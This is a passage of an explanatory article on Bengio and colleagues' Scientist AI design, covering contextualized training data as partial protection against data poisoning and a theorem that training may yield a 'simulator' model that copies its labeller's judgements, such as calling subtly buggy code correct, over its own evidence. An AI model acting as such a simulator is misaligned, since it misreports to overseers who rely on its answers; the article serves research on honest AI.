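The 90 critical pages that censors deleted would leave no records. In principle the mathematics can handle this, because it includes variables that represent which statements the collectors picked. A predictor that modeled how the censors worked could infer that the absence of criticism means little. But it would have to learn about the censors from text they didn't control.

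Contextualization gives some protection against deliberate poisoning. It turns a planted page into evidence that a site published certain words, and any instruction on the page into something that somebody wrote. Bengio and colleagues call this protection partial, since an attacker might instead target the program that rewrites the text.

### Rewriting a whole corpus

Nobody can yet run the pipeline, because the paper lists requirements for contextualization but gives no finished algorithm. A working version would have to find the source of each claim across trillions of tokens, including claims quoted inside quotations. Web crawls seldom record who wrote a page, so many records would name only the site.

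Deciding what counts as verified is also harder than the definition suggests. One of the paper's examples of a verified fact is "The Earth orbits the Sun", which is a theory supported by many measurements, not itself a measurement, a computation or a proof. The example is harmless because the theory is right. But once a pipeline admits well-supported theories, someone has to decide which ones qualify, and the model will be trained to treat them as certain, including any that are wrong. The paper predicts that such errors will be rare, and it recommends checking for suspicious records and giving more cautious answers where the data may be unreliable.

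On the 80,000 Hours podcast, host Rob Wiblin suggested a quick first version to Bengio. Language models would label who said what, and the verified set would contain statements that 99.9% of people would agree with. Bengio replied that this was the plan. Such a prototype could test whether the training works at all, but it would be a poor test of whether the predictor can tell truth from consensus, because it would use near-universal agreement to decide which statements get factual syntax.

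Fornasiere and colleagues report no experiments in the 2026 paper, though they write that LawZero is testing the components at increasing scales. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he wanted to train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch and also to fine-tune existing ones. Fine-tuning is cheaper, but the mathematical guarantees require training from scratch.

The experiments with tags and web addresses are related, but they used the ordinary training target and did not treat the truth of a claim as a latent variable. Researchers could test the full idea on a small scale with an artificial corpus of copied press releases. They could train one model on the raw text and others on rewritten versions, with and without a record of the copying, then compare the models' answers about claims that most pages get wrong.

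### An impossibility result

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that a broad class of training methods can't guarantee honest answers. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the system's own model of the world. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally give an honest answer that isn't truthful. If a system is sufficiently capable and has enough information, the honest answer is also the truthful one.

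Rewarding correct answers might therefore seem enough to produce honesty. The difficulty is that somebody has to judge which answers are correct. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and a model learns to give the same labels. Write $D$ for the model's answer, $E$ for the engineer's judgement and $Y$ for whether the code really is correct. Two goals fit the training:

$$\text{honest: } D=\arg\max_y P(Y=y\mid\text{inputs}),\qquad \text{simulator: } D=E.$$

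If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, both goals lead to the same answers. When code later contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, the honest model reports the bug, while the simulator calls the code correct. A training method that doesn't favor any of the models that do equally well in training may produce either one. The theorem shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show how often training would fail to produce an honest model.

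A second theorem covers an engineer who does make mistakes during training. If the model can learn to predict those mistakes, the best-scoring answer is sometimes one that the model's own evidence counts against, so every fully capable model is a simulator.

Both results assume that the developers and the model describe the world with the same variables, that the model correctly observes its inputs, and that it answers each question with a single value. The second also assumes that answers affect only the reward.

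Friedl and colleagues write that their results apply equally to systems like Scientist AI, citing a 2025 version of the proposal. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers. Taken literally, though, the theorems don't cover the 2026 design, because its predictor reports probabilities and Friedl and colleagues define the problem only for single answers. Bengio and colleagues also require a training objective that is minimized only when the predictor matches the posterior on every question. Such an objective would score an honest predictor and a simulator differently.

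But the paper doesn't show how to build that objective. If the objective depends only on how well a predictor explains the records, two predictors could tie even though one uses factual syntax for what is true and the other uses it for what the pipeline would accept as verified. Reporting probabilities wouldn't separate them, since the second could give well-calibrated probabilities that the pipeline would accept a claim.

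Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly solves the problem. Their main reply is that the hypotheses are in ordinary language, so users know which variable they are asking about, and that the Explainer has to state the hypotheses behind an answer. The predictor might still have inferred things it can't put into words.

In his 2025 talk, Bengio made the more limited claim that, at worst, the predictor would confirm only what people could have deduced and answer "unknown" to everything else. Its answers might omit knowledge, but with enough data and computation, the confident ones could be trusted. This works if the process that supplies verified facts supplies nothing when it can't establish the truth, as when a proof checker rejects an incomplete proof. The engineer in the example instead confidently approves faulty code. A language model that picks out "facts" from web pages could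 make the same kind of mistake, and if its mistakes followed a pattern, a predictor trained on its labels would do best by learning that pattern too.
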